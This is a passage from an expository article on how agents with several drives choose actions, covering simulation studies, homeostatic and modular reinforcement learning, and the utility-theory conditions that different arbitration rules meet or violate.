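| Drive model | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Winner-take-all hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's model | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

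Free flow without the revisions scored zero.

Lorenz's model did badly because the level in the tank depends on the past. In Tyrrell's version, each step added 2.2 times the current shortage of food to the tank for feeding. After 50 steps with a shortage of 0.4, the tank would have gained 44 units. It would have gained only 22 if the shortage had averaged 0.2 over those steps and ended at 0.4, even though the animal would need food just as much. The animal was unusually persistent, but it often pursued the wrong goal for the moment.

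The two hierarchies make the most informative comparison because they shared most of their structure and weights. Free flow produced about a third more matings than the winner-take-all hierarchy. The hierarchy alone seems to have contributed little, since the winner-take-all version did no better than the drive model. In the world with changed perception, where vegetation hid more of the animal's surroundings, free flow's lead was small enough to be due to chance. This makes sense because free flow's advantage is that it uses more information, and the animal had less of it in that world.

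Tyrrell proposed free flow as the best of the approaches tested and listed fourteen requirements for future mechanisms, including that no single system should shut down the others and that a mechanism should be able to find compromises. The scores support this less strongly than they appear to, because Tyrrell set every mechanism's parameters by hand, after failing to get an automatic search to work, and revised the free-flow design in the same simulation later used to rank it. Tyrrell compared the simulation to a canary in a coal mine. A bad result is a warning, but only an explanation of the fault shows that it would recur elsewhere. By that standard, the case against Maes's network and Lorenz's model is fairly strong, and stronger than the case that winner-take-all must do worse than free flow.

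### A ranked list does as well

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later put a much simpler agent, Edmund, into the same simulation. At every step, Edmund goes down a ranked list of drives and gives control to the first one whose trigger is true. In order, the drives are fleeing, mating, getting its bearings if it is nearly lost, going home at dusk, looking around, using food or water, moving on, and sleeping. After looking around, Edmund ignores that drive for at least five steps so that lower-ranked drives can take control. Edmund uses another ranked list within the chosen drive to pick the action.

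Edmund therefore combines fixed priorities with a winner-take-all hierarchy. It does not weigh hunger against fear. Like Simon's organism, it relies on thresholds and interruptions. Bryson compared it with Tyrrell's own free-flow program, first in the original four worlds and then in versions with much less food:

| World | Edmund | Free flow | Edmund, scarce food | Free flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
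| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception changed | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation changed | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement changed | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund clearly won in three of the four original worlds and clearly lost in the fourth, where running and mating use less energy. Its lead over all four was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, it was well ahead overall, averaging 8.3 matings to 6.1.

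These results undermine Tyrrell's claim that a good mechanism must keep every drive active until the last step. Edmund does not do this, yet it performs at least as well. Free flow's earlier advantage was over one particular winner-take-all hierarchy, built largely from parts that Tyrrell had tuned for free flow.

Compromises can still be useful, however. An early version of Edmund kept having accidents at cliffs while chasing mates. Bryson fixed this by making the routine that picks a direction during the chase take cliffs and dangerous animals into account. This is the same kind of compromise as going west towards the food while keeping clear of the drop, but in Edmund it happens inside one behaviour, after mating has won control. A designer can apparently get much of the benefit of free flow by combining information only where it matters.

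Edmund also received more tuning than the free-flow agent. Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random values for six important thresholds and then retested the best sets, which raised Edmund's score by a quarter. The free-flow agent had no comparable search. Bryson's main argument is that this difference is itself a reason to prefer simple designs. Edmund has 26 thresholds, only six of them with unusual values, while the free-flow agent has 264 weights and 339 nodes. An engineer, evolution or a learning process therefore has far fewer numbers to get right in Edmund. An agent that ignores some of what it senses may thus do better than one that uses everything, because it is easier to design well.

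### A score that no agent calculates

Both studies rank their agents by a single number, the average count of matings, but none of the agents calculates or predicts it. Tyrrell explains that an agent in a small world could do so by working backwards from the end of its life, finding the action with the highest expected number of matings in each possible state. But the simulated world has something like 10^100 states, the animal's lifespan varies, and nobody can work out the probabilities accurately.

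The agents therefore use substitutes. In the drive model, the strength of thirst is

0.95 × (shortage of water + shortage of water × nearness and size of the water source).

When the simulated animal has a water shortage of 0.4 and can't see or remember any water, its drive to drink has a strength of 0.38. At a full pool, the strength is 0.76. The mating drive is at 0.92 when a mate has responded to courtship, and the escape drive is at 0.99 when a predator is close. Tyrrell treats these numbers as rough estimates of how much each choice adds to future matings. Tyrrell checked the estimates by counting matings and adjusting the constants, and the animal has no mechanism for checking them itself.

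The designers' goal was to maximize matings, while the agents had other goals, such as water, warmth and distance from predators. An agent given the designers' goal directly can be worse at achieving it. Bryson's first version of Edmund had mating as its only drive. It lived for less than half a day on average and mated about twice, which was still more than Maes's network. The finished version, which spends much of its time on other things, mated about nine times in the standard world. Edmund needed a separate drive to flee from predators because it could not predict the consequences of its actions. An agent that could predict them would have fled so that it could mate later.

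The difference between the two kinds of goal also matters when conditions change. In the standard world, food scarcity cut the free-flow agent's score by 41 per cent and Edmund's by 10 per cent, which suggests that much of the free-flow agent's loss was avoidable. The free-flow agent kept the weights that Tyrrell had chosen for a world with more food, whereas an agent that calculated its expected matings could have changed how much weight it gave to finding food.

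## Agents that learn a separate value for each drive

An agent can learn the kind of numbers that Tyrrell set by hand. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many of these agents store action values, written Q(x, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *x*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so when γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1.

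In Q-learning, the best-known method, an agent that takes action *a* in situation *x*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *y* moves Q(x, a) a little way towards

r + γ × (the highest action value in *y*).

After enough experience, the action with the highest value is usually a good choice. An agent with several drives can learn these values from one reward that covers all its needs. Alternatively, each drive can have its own reward and learner, and an arbitration rule must then combine the learners' values.

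### One reward for every need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the version with one reward. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each variable has a set point, the level that the body tries to maintain. If *h*₁ is the current level of the first variable and *h*₁* is its set point, the animal's total drive is

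D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m),

which measures how far the body is from all its set points together. The reward for an action is the amount by which its outcome reduces *D*. Food therefore rewards a hungry animal and punishes an overfed one.

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how needs affect each other. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 2, an animal that is 2 units short of water and lacks nothing else has a drive of √16, or 4. Drinking one unit of water reduces the drive to 1, a reward of 3. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the same drink reduces its drive from 9.85 to 9.06, a reward of 0.79. Severe hunger makes water less rewarding, which fits experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another. A shortage of calcium, for example, reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

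Keramati and Gutkin then proved that collecting this reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal. Suppose that the drive starts at *D*₀ and passes through *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on until it reaches zero. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive level after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

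total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set points. The animal cannot change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the one with the least deviation.

The proof holds only if future rewards are discounted. Suppose an animal has a drive of 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. If its drive falls to 4 and then to 0, its total reward is 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. If its drive first climbs to 30 and then falls to 0, the total is −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. Without discounting, both totals would be 10, even though the second route might kill the animal.

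An agent of this kind has many needs but only one objective. It may choose water over food in the morning and food over water in the afternoon, which looks inconsistent to an observer who sees only the food and water. A single utility function fits both choices if each outcome includes the state of the agent's body.

The agent can also act before a need arises, which simple drive models cannot explain. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop was clear on the first day but gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because a small deviation now prevented a larger one later.

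The equivalence holds only if the reward matches the true effect on the body, and an animal has to estimate that effect before it has digested anything. Thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered to the stomach, although both satisfied their thirst equally. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the effect from taste, which would explain why they seek saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus to its reward. When the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, a bonus of *T* on food that raises the internal level by *K* has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), so the simulated animal overeats. The theory does not cover rewards without an obvious set point, such as novelty, or explain why parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

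### One learner for each drive

A single learner has to learn what to do in every combination of needs and surroundings. Humphrys's *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996) studied this problem with a simulated house robot that vacuums, puts out fires, watches strangers, keeps out of the family's way and returns to its plug to recharge. The robot's sensors distinguish 1.2 million situations, so with nine possible actions, a full table would need 10.8 million action values. A learner that handles only dirt needs only the direction of the nearest dirt and whether the vacuum bag is full, which gives 20 situations and 180 action values.

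Writing a single reward function that covers every drive is also harder than it looks. Under one reward function that Humphrys tried, the agent's best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug non-stop.

Separate learners make both jobs easier, but they don't determine what the body should do. Suppose that an animal can eat, drink or go to a spot between the food and the water, and that its two learners value these options as follows:

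| Option | Hunger's value | Thirst's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to the spot between | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the strongest single bid wins, the animal eats, because 10 is the highest value in either column. If thirst always has priority, it drinks. Greatest-mass Q-learning adds the values for each option and takes the highest total, so it sends the animal to the spot between. The three cases differ only in the arbitration rule, since the animal's drives and everything it has learned are the same in each.

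Humphrys's own rule, W-learning, compares the learners' losses. Each learner proposes the action it values most, with a weight *W*, and the action with the highest weight wins. Every losing learner then adjusts its weight towards the difference between the value it expected from its own action and what it got instead, counting both the immediate reward and the value it expects from the new situation. A learner that loses little when another learner's action is chosen ends up with a low weight. Humphrys calls this approach minimizing the worst unhappiness.

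In the example, thirst loses 9 if the animal eats and hunger loses 10 if it drinks, so the animal eats. If fruit grew beside the stream, going there to drink might be worth 9 to hunger instead of 0. Hunger would then lose only 1 if the animal drank, so W-learning would choose drinking, while the strongest-bid rule would still choose eating. W-learning can therefore choose an option that suits one drive well and another nearly as well. It still never chooses the spot between, where hunger would lose 4 and thirst 3, because neither learner proposes it.

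Humphrys tested several rules in the simulated house. The robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and it lost points for getting in the family's way, letting a fire burn or leaving a stranger unwatched. These were the scores per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One learner for everything | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with fixed priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each learner seeing only its own part of the situation | 13.4 |
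| Separate learners with a learned switch | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with weights based on the full situation | 14.9 |
| Strongest single bid | 15.3 |
| W-learning, with losses read directly from the action values | 18.2 |

The single learner did worst, partly because a full table of values was too large for Humphrys's computer, so he had to approximate the values with small neural networks. The comparison also favours the W-learning and strongest-bid agents, because Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the best size of each drive's reward in these agents, with populations of 60 candidates over about 30 generations. Neither the single learner nor the learned switch had a comparable search, but the switch still scored more than twice as much, so dividing the problem seems to have helped in itself.

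The search was necessary because the sizes of the rewards determine how much each drive counts against the others. If thirst's rewards in the example were three times as large, its values would be 0, 27 and 18, and the sum would favour drinking by 27 to 24. The learners cannot find the right sizes from their own rewards, so Humphrys's search found them by scoring each candidate on the points above. The score shaped the agents, but they never calculated it themselves, and the same was true of Tyrrell's count of matings.

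Humphrys also described adding the values to "maximize collective happiness", but had not yet tested it. One worry was that small gains for most learners could outweigh a permanent loss for one. If seven learners each gain 1 from moving on and an eighth permanently loses 6, moving on still has the higher total.

### What happens when every learner counts on being in charge

Adding the values has a less obvious fault. In Q-learning, each learner updates its values using the highest action value in the next situation, which assumes that it will choose the next action itself. But the arbitration rule makes that choice, and may select an action that suits another drive. Each learner therefore tends to overrate actions that keep its own preferred option available.

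An animal stands at a crossroads, with food, water and salt each one step away in a different direction. Each is worth 10 to its own drive, γ is 0.9, and each learner counts only the next reward of its own kind. If the animal goes to the food, the hunger learner gets 10. The thirst learner values this move at 8.1, calculated as if the animal will then come back and reach the water on the third step. The same is true for salt, so the total is 26.2. Staying is worth 9 to each learner, calculated as if the animal will go to that learner's resource on the next step, so the total is 27. The animal therefore stays, and because nothing changes, it keeps staying until it starves, like Buridan's ass. With only food and water, the totals would be 18.1 for going and 18 for staying, so it would leave.

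Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how to correct this. They kept the arbitrator, which adds up the learners' values and takes the action with the highest total, but trained each learner with a method called Sarsa. Sarsa updates a learner's values using the value of the action the agent actually takes in the next situation, instead of the highest action value there. At the crossroads, when the animal stays put twice in a row, each learner now moves its value for staying towards 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Once all three values have fallen that far, staying is worth 24.3 in total, less than going to the food, so the animal goes to the food.

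Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent learns the best possible behaviour with Sarsa but can settle on something worse with Q-learning. Sarsa works because all the learners evaluate the same behaviour, the one the agent actually follows. The long-run value of the summed rewards then equals the sum of the separate long-run values, so the arbitrator's total for each action is the value a single learner would find if its reward were the sum of all the drives' rewards.

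So separate drives, each with its own reward and its own learner, can produce an agent that maximizes a single quantity. "Best possible" means best for the sum of the rewards, and the designer sets the trade-offs between drives by choosing the sizes of those rewards. Strict priority for thirst would not generally maximize this sum, as the choice of drinking in the table shows. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which the next section explains, derives weighted sums of this kind from general conditions on preferences.

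A sum of separate rewards cannot represent every objective, though. It matches Keramati and Gutkin's drive exactly when *m* is 1, because *D* is then a sum with one term for each need. When *m* is 2, the value of a drink depends on how hungry the animal is, but a thirst learner whose reward depends only on water would get the same reward for the drink however hungry the animal is.

### Four networks against one

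Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent lived on a small grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It sensed its four internal variables and could see its own square and the eight around it. Each variable started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The resources never ran out, but the agent's other three variables kept falling while it stayed in one corner. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its needs were growing.

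One version used a single neural network, with Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction as its reward. The other used four smaller networks, one for each variable, and took the action with the highest total value across them. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network, 0.5, and used it for both.

The first test varied the amount of early exploration. A learning agent usually starts by acting at random, because otherwise it might settle for the first passable option it finds. The researchers reduced the share of random actions from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000. The single network stayed closer to its set points when this period was longer. The four networks did about equally well however long the period was, and with one step they matched or beat the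 single network's best results.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between drives replaces random exploration, because exploiting what one drive has learned gives the others new experience. When hunger determines the action, the agent goes to places where the thirst network would never have led it, and the thirst network learns what is there.

In the second test, which the researchers ran 50 times for each version, they fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through the agent's life. Neither version had encountered such a level before, and the agent could not change it. With the single network, the other three variables moved away from their set points and did not clearly recover, while with the four networks they stayed close to them.

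Dulberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the modular design is robust, but their reward formula could also explain it. They used exponents of 4 and 2, which means they added up the fourth powers of all the deviations, took the square root, and rewarded the single network by the amount this number fell. The fourth variable, fixed at 20, was 15 units from its set point and added 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum. If one other variable is one unit short and the rest are at their set points, correcting the shortage earns a reward of 1 when the fourth variable is also at its set point. When the fourth variable is stuck at 20, the same correction earns about 0.002. The separate network for the variable that was short would earn 1 either way. The single network may therefore have neglected its other needs because it got almost no reward for meeting them.

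All four separate networks also received the strange reading as an input, and they handled it. That counts in their favour, but their rewards were still intact and could correct any mistakes. A fairer comparison would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards. The difference in rewards also affects the exploration test, where the two versions again had slightly different goals. The second test shows that when needs are combined into one distance, a need the agent can do nothing about may outweigh all the others.

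The four networks also used a form of Q-learning, which Russell and Zimdars had found to give worse behaviour when the values are added, but they still won. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so the networks had little future reward to overestimate. And in a life of 30,000 steps, much of it spent learning, finding a good behaviour quickly matters more than finding the best possible one.

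The same researchers simulated a wider range of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without added randomness and adapted better when their surroundings changed. They also kept their variables in balance as the number of conflicting needs increased. Further analysis suggested that these advantages came from the exploration caused by conflict between drives and from separate networks representing the information relevant to each drive more efficiently.

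### Beyond the grid

Most later work on agents with set points has kept the single reward and made the bodies and worlds more realistic. In Keramati and Gutkin's original framework, time passes in separate steps and the body does not change while the agent is inactive. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) removed both restrictions in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. Their agent's internal levels drift constantly, its muscles tire as it moves, and it grows sleepy if it goes too long without rest. It still learned to keep two resources near their set points. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses deep networks to apply the framework to diet over long periods.

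*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, describes such agents learning from camera images, controlling continuous movements of a whole body and running on a physical robot. It describes the modular version as more efficient in complex environments. It also notes that having several needs complicates exploration for any agent of this kind, because the agent has to exploit what it has found for one need while exploring for another. An animal that has found water, for example, should keep using it for its thirst while it searches for food. More recent proposals would give AI agents bodies that can fail, in the hope of making them more trustworthy, but these are still mainly outlines for research.

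Yoshida and colleagues also discuss needs that depend on each other. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover, so the total deviation over the illness is smaller. An agent with a single reward can learn to accept the fever. Separate learners can produce the same behaviour if an arbitrator adds their values, because the gain to the immune system can outweigh the loss to temperature control. If the arbitrator always put temperature first, the agent would fight the fever and stay ill longer.

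## When a bundle of drives can be described by one utility function

An arbitrator that adds up its drives' values will accept a fever, while one that always puts temperature first will fight it. Both follow fixed rules, but only the first acts as an expected-utility maximizer. One can classify other arbitration rules by checking whether they meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

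If each drive, taken alone, meets all four conditions and so has its own utility function, then any failure comes from how the agent combines its drives.

| Arbitration rule | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Nothing |
| Strongest single bid | Independence |
| Majority vote | Transitivity |
| Strict priority | Continuity |
| Strict priority that ignores small differences | Transitivity |
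| Smallest worst loss | The assumption that a preference between two options does not depend on a third |
| Veto rule | Completeness |

### Sums and strongest bids

A fixed weighted sum of the drives' values is itself a utility function. Adding the drives' weighted expected values for an action gives the expected value of that function.

As with Keramati and Gutkin's agent, a utility function still fits when needs change, provided the animal's internal state counts as part of the outcome. Suppose a meal is worth twice the animal's hunger and a drink twice its thirst. With hunger at 5 and thirst at 3, eating scores 10 and drinking scores 6, so the animal eats. After the meal, hunger is at 1, so eating scores 2, drinking still scores 6, and the animal drinks. The same formula accounts for both choices and predicts what the animal will do at levels of hunger nobody has observed yet.

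The strongest-bid rule scores each option by the highest value that any drive puts on it. In the earlier example, eating was worth 10 to hunger and 0 to thirst, drinking was worth 0 to hunger and 9 to thirst, and a spot between the food and the water was worth 6 to each. The rule therefore ranks eating first, drinking second and the spot third. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the animal gets to eat, and the animal must choose in advance what to do if it doesn't. A toss between eating and drinking is worth 5 to hunger and 4.5 to thirst, so its score is 5. A toss between eating and the spot is worth 8 to hunger and 3 to thirst, so its score is 8. The animal therefore chooses the spot as its fallback, although it would choose drinking over the spot if there were no coin toss. This violates independence, which requires that the chance of eating, because it is the same in both gambles,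 not affect the choice between drinking and the spot.

Tyrrell's compromise between the largest score and the sum fails in the same way. With its constant at 0.25, drinking scores 9 and the spot 7.2, but with the coin toss drinking scores 5.9 and the spot 8.6. An agent could avoid the problem by finding the highest value for each outcome and then averaging. An arbitrator that receives only action values from separate learners can't do this, because each learner has already averaged over the outcomes.

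### Majority votes

Suppose three drives choose between options A, B and C by majority vote. Hunger ranks them A, B, C. Thirst ranks them B, C, A, and fear ranks them C, A, B. Hunger and fear rank A above B, hunger and thirst rank B above C, and thirst and fear rank C above A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, even though each drive's own ranking is consistent.

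Bar-Hillel and Margalit's *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* describes an experiment in which the mathematician Kenneth May looked for this pattern in people. He offered 62 college students hypothetical choices between three marriage candidates. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Each candidate beats one of the others on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students made circular choices, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the same preferences a majority vote of the qualities would give. If the direction of each circle had been random, the chance of all 17 going in the same direction would have been one in 65,536.

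May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. His experiment gives that conclusion only modest support. Some students' preferences among the candidates formed a circle, but the other 45 students ranked them without one, and 21 of those ranked them from most to least intelligent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can trade one quality off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their preferences are circular.

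Requiring a larger majority does not rule out circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a chooser who picks whichever of two options is better in at least eleven of twelve respects. Suppose there are twelve options, which rank from best to worst as 1 to 12 in the first respect, 2 to 12 and then 1 in the second, and so on. Each option then beats the next in every respect but one, and option 12 beats option 1 by the same margin.

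Even a single drive can produce a circle of preferences if it favors the option more likely to yield more, instead of comparing average yields. Suppose one bush yields 2, 4 or 9 berries with equal probability, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first is more likely to yield more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with a probability of five in nine. All three average 5 berries, so a drive that values every berry equally would be indifferent between them. *Voting paradox with a single voter* discusses such circles and concludes that choosing in a circle can sometimes be justified.

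### Strict priority

Suppose that an animal always puts safety first and uses food only to break ties. It prefers a safe meal to safety without a meal, and it prefers either to being killed by a predator. Continuity requires the animal to prefer a gamble between the safe meal and death to safety without a meal if the chance of death is small enough. This animal refuses the gamble however small that chance is, so its preferences violate continuity, although they meet the other three conditions. One number per outcome cannot represent these preferences, but two can if the animal compares the second numbers only when the first are equal.

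An observer could rarely tell strict priority for safety over food from a weighted sum that counts safety a billion times as heavily, because the two make the same choices unless the difference in risk is extremely small. The practical problem with strict priority is that food would affect the choice only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

The natural fix is to ignore small differences in risk. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this form, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit illustrate them with an employer who compares job candidates by intelligence and considers experience only when their test scores are close. Suppose an animal ignores differences in risk of less than three percentage points. The north bank has a risk of 6 per cent and seven units of food, the east bank 4 per cent and three units, and the south bank 2 per cent and one unit. The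 animal prefers north to east and east to south because of the food, but it prefers south to north because the four-point difference in risk is large enough to count. Food now influences the animal's choices again, but its preferences are intransitive. Tversky selected people who seemed to choose by such a rule and correctly predicted where their preferences would form a cycle.

### The smallest worst loss, and the veto

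Humphrys's W-learning compares how much each drive would lose if another drive chose the action. It considers only the action each drive rates highest. A fuller version would consider every possible action and choose the one that minimizes the largest loss to any drive.

Suppose option A is worth 6 to hunger and 3 to thirst, and option B is worth 3 to hunger and 5 to thirst. A drive's loss is the difference between its value for the best available option and its value for the chosen one. Choosing A gives thirst a loss of 2, and choosing B gives hunger a loss of 3. The rule picks the option whose worst loss is smallest, which is A. Now add option C, worth 0 to hunger and 9 to thirst. The best available value for thirst rises to 9, so thirst's loss is 6 under A and 4 under B. Hunger's loss is still 3 under B, and it is 6 under C. The worst losses are now 6 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so the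 rule picks B.

Adding an option that the agent doesn't take has changed its choice between the other two. With only two options and two drives, this rule always agrees with adding up the values. An observer who saw the agent choose between pairs would therefore infer utilities of 9 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, but when offered all three, the agent picks B, the worst of them. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes that a preference between two options depends only on those two. This assumption is different from independence, which is a condition about gambles. A drive's loss depends on what the agent turned down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit put choices with this feature in a separate class, and they think the usual argument against circular preferences does not apply to it.

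Under a veto rule, the agent rejects any change that is worse for one of its drives. It stays at A because B is worse for hunger, and it stays at B because A is worse for thirst. A slightly improved B, worth 4 to hunger and 6 to thirst, shows that the agent is not indifferent between A and B. The agent would move from B to the improved B, so if it were indifferent between A and B, it would also move from A to the improved B. It does not, because the improved B is still worse than A for hunger. The agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, so its preferences are incomplete, though they are still transitive and independent.

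Economists represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set assigns the first a higher value. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites work on the harder problem of combining the preferences of several such individuals.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Most of these rules fail in some way, and a theorem explains why. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with people and the society they form, but the mathematics applies equally to drives and the agent they control. It needs three assumptions:

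- each drive's preferences meet the four conditions;
- the whole agent's preferences also meet them;
- if every drive is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.

It follows that the agent's utility has the form

*c* + *w*₁ × (value to drive 1) + *w*₂ × (value to drive 2) + …,

where *c* and the weights are constants that stay the same in every situation.

The proof starts from the third assumption, by which two options have the same utility for the agent if each drive values them equally. The agent's utility therefore depends only on the list of the drives' values. Each drive's value for a coin toss between two options is the average of its values for those options. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, its utility for the toss is also the average of its utilities for the two options. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the drives' values plus a constant,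 because only functions of that form preserve averages.

The weights need not be positive. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the third assumption allows a group to do the opposite of what its one sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. We can rule this out, and make all the weights positive, by also requiring the agent to prefer an option whenever some drive prefers it and none prefers the alternative.

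Harsanyi believed that the theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize the total of people's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that the economist Amartya Sen later dismissed it as hardly relevant to ethics. For drives, the theorem's main limitation is that it proves that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are, such as whether thirst should count twice as much as hunger or half as much.

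A designer who wants to respect unanimity among the drives without using a weighted sum has to give up one of the other assumptions. Every rule in the table respects unanimous indifference, but every rule except the sum violates at least one other assumption. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends the study of such combinations of drives to preferences like those that strict priority and the veto rule produce.

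A designer can also keep the four conditions and give up unanimity, as Keramati and Gutkin's measure of total drive does when its exponents are 4 and 2. For example, an animal might choose between two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. The first leaves it either two units short of both food and water or short of neither. The second leaves it two units short of either food or water, but not both. Both gambles carry the same even chance of a two-unit food shortage, and the same is true for water, so they are equally good for hunger and equally good for thirst. But the animal's total drive averages 2.83 under the first gamble and 4 under the second, so it prefers the gamble in which the shortages occur together. Its choices maximize expected utility, but that utility can't be written as a weighted sum of separate hunger and thirst values.

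The last way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let the drives disagree about the facts, since the theorem, as Pitis notes, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose that a thicket holds either food or water, that food is worth 10 to hunger and water 10 to thirst, and that staying put is worth 6 to each. Hunger assigns a 90 per cent probability to food, and thirst assigns the same probability to water. Both prefer to go, because each expects 9 from going. But an agent that adds their values with equal weights and a single set of probabilities will stay, because staying is worth 12 in total and going is worth 10 whatever the true probability. Learners like Humphrys's could easily come to disagree like this, because each sees only part of the situation. Pitis suggests evaluating every drive's preferences with the probabilities of the agent that combines them.

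The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses what an AI that serves humanity should maximize. It recommends keeping the theorem's assumptions and dropping any wish that conflicts with them, such as a bonus for equality. This advice is sound only if the assumptions are justified, which depends on what an agent loses by violating them.

### Drives that look different distances ahead

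Drives may differ in how steeply they discount future outcomes as well as in which outcomes they favor, and then even a fixed weighted sum can fail.

Suppose that one drive has a discount factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, and that both value the same immediate reward equally. Ten units now are worth 10 to each drive, or 20 in total. Twelve units one step later are worth 12 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.9 = 16.8, so the agent takes the ten. If both rewards are moved ten steps further away, the ten units are worth about 3.50 and the twelve about 3.77. The agent now plans to wait for the twelve, but it switches to the ten when the smaller reward is two steps away. This happens because the drive with the lower discount factor has almost no influence on choices between distant rewards, but enough influence to reverse the plan when the rewards are close.

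Pitis gives a more damaging example, in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives these totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

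The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that no choice of fixed weights solves this in general. If the drives' discount factors can differ, an agent that considers only its present situation cannot both satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and keep the same preferences between plans over time. When one of two drives is indifferent between two plans, the agent has to discount the future as the other drive does. This holds for each drive, so the agent would need two discount factors at once. Russell and Zimdars's learners avoid the problem because they all share one discount factor.

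The remedy is for the agent to multiply each drive's weight by that drive's own discount factor after each step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This requires storing only one extra number per drive. As with hunger, a utility function fits once the description of the agent's state includes these weights.

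This consistency leaves the short-sighted drive with almost no influence after ten steps, when play's weight relative to work's has fallen to about 1/350 of its starting value. If the drive were hunger, this would be dangerous for an animal. Pitis objects that the agent's preferences at the first moment control all its later choices, and proposes moving the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step. In a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, one such compromise played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. It scored 3.105 by the agent's initial preferences, against a maximum of 3.200, while still adapting to the new taste for play.

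### Does every behaviour maximize something?

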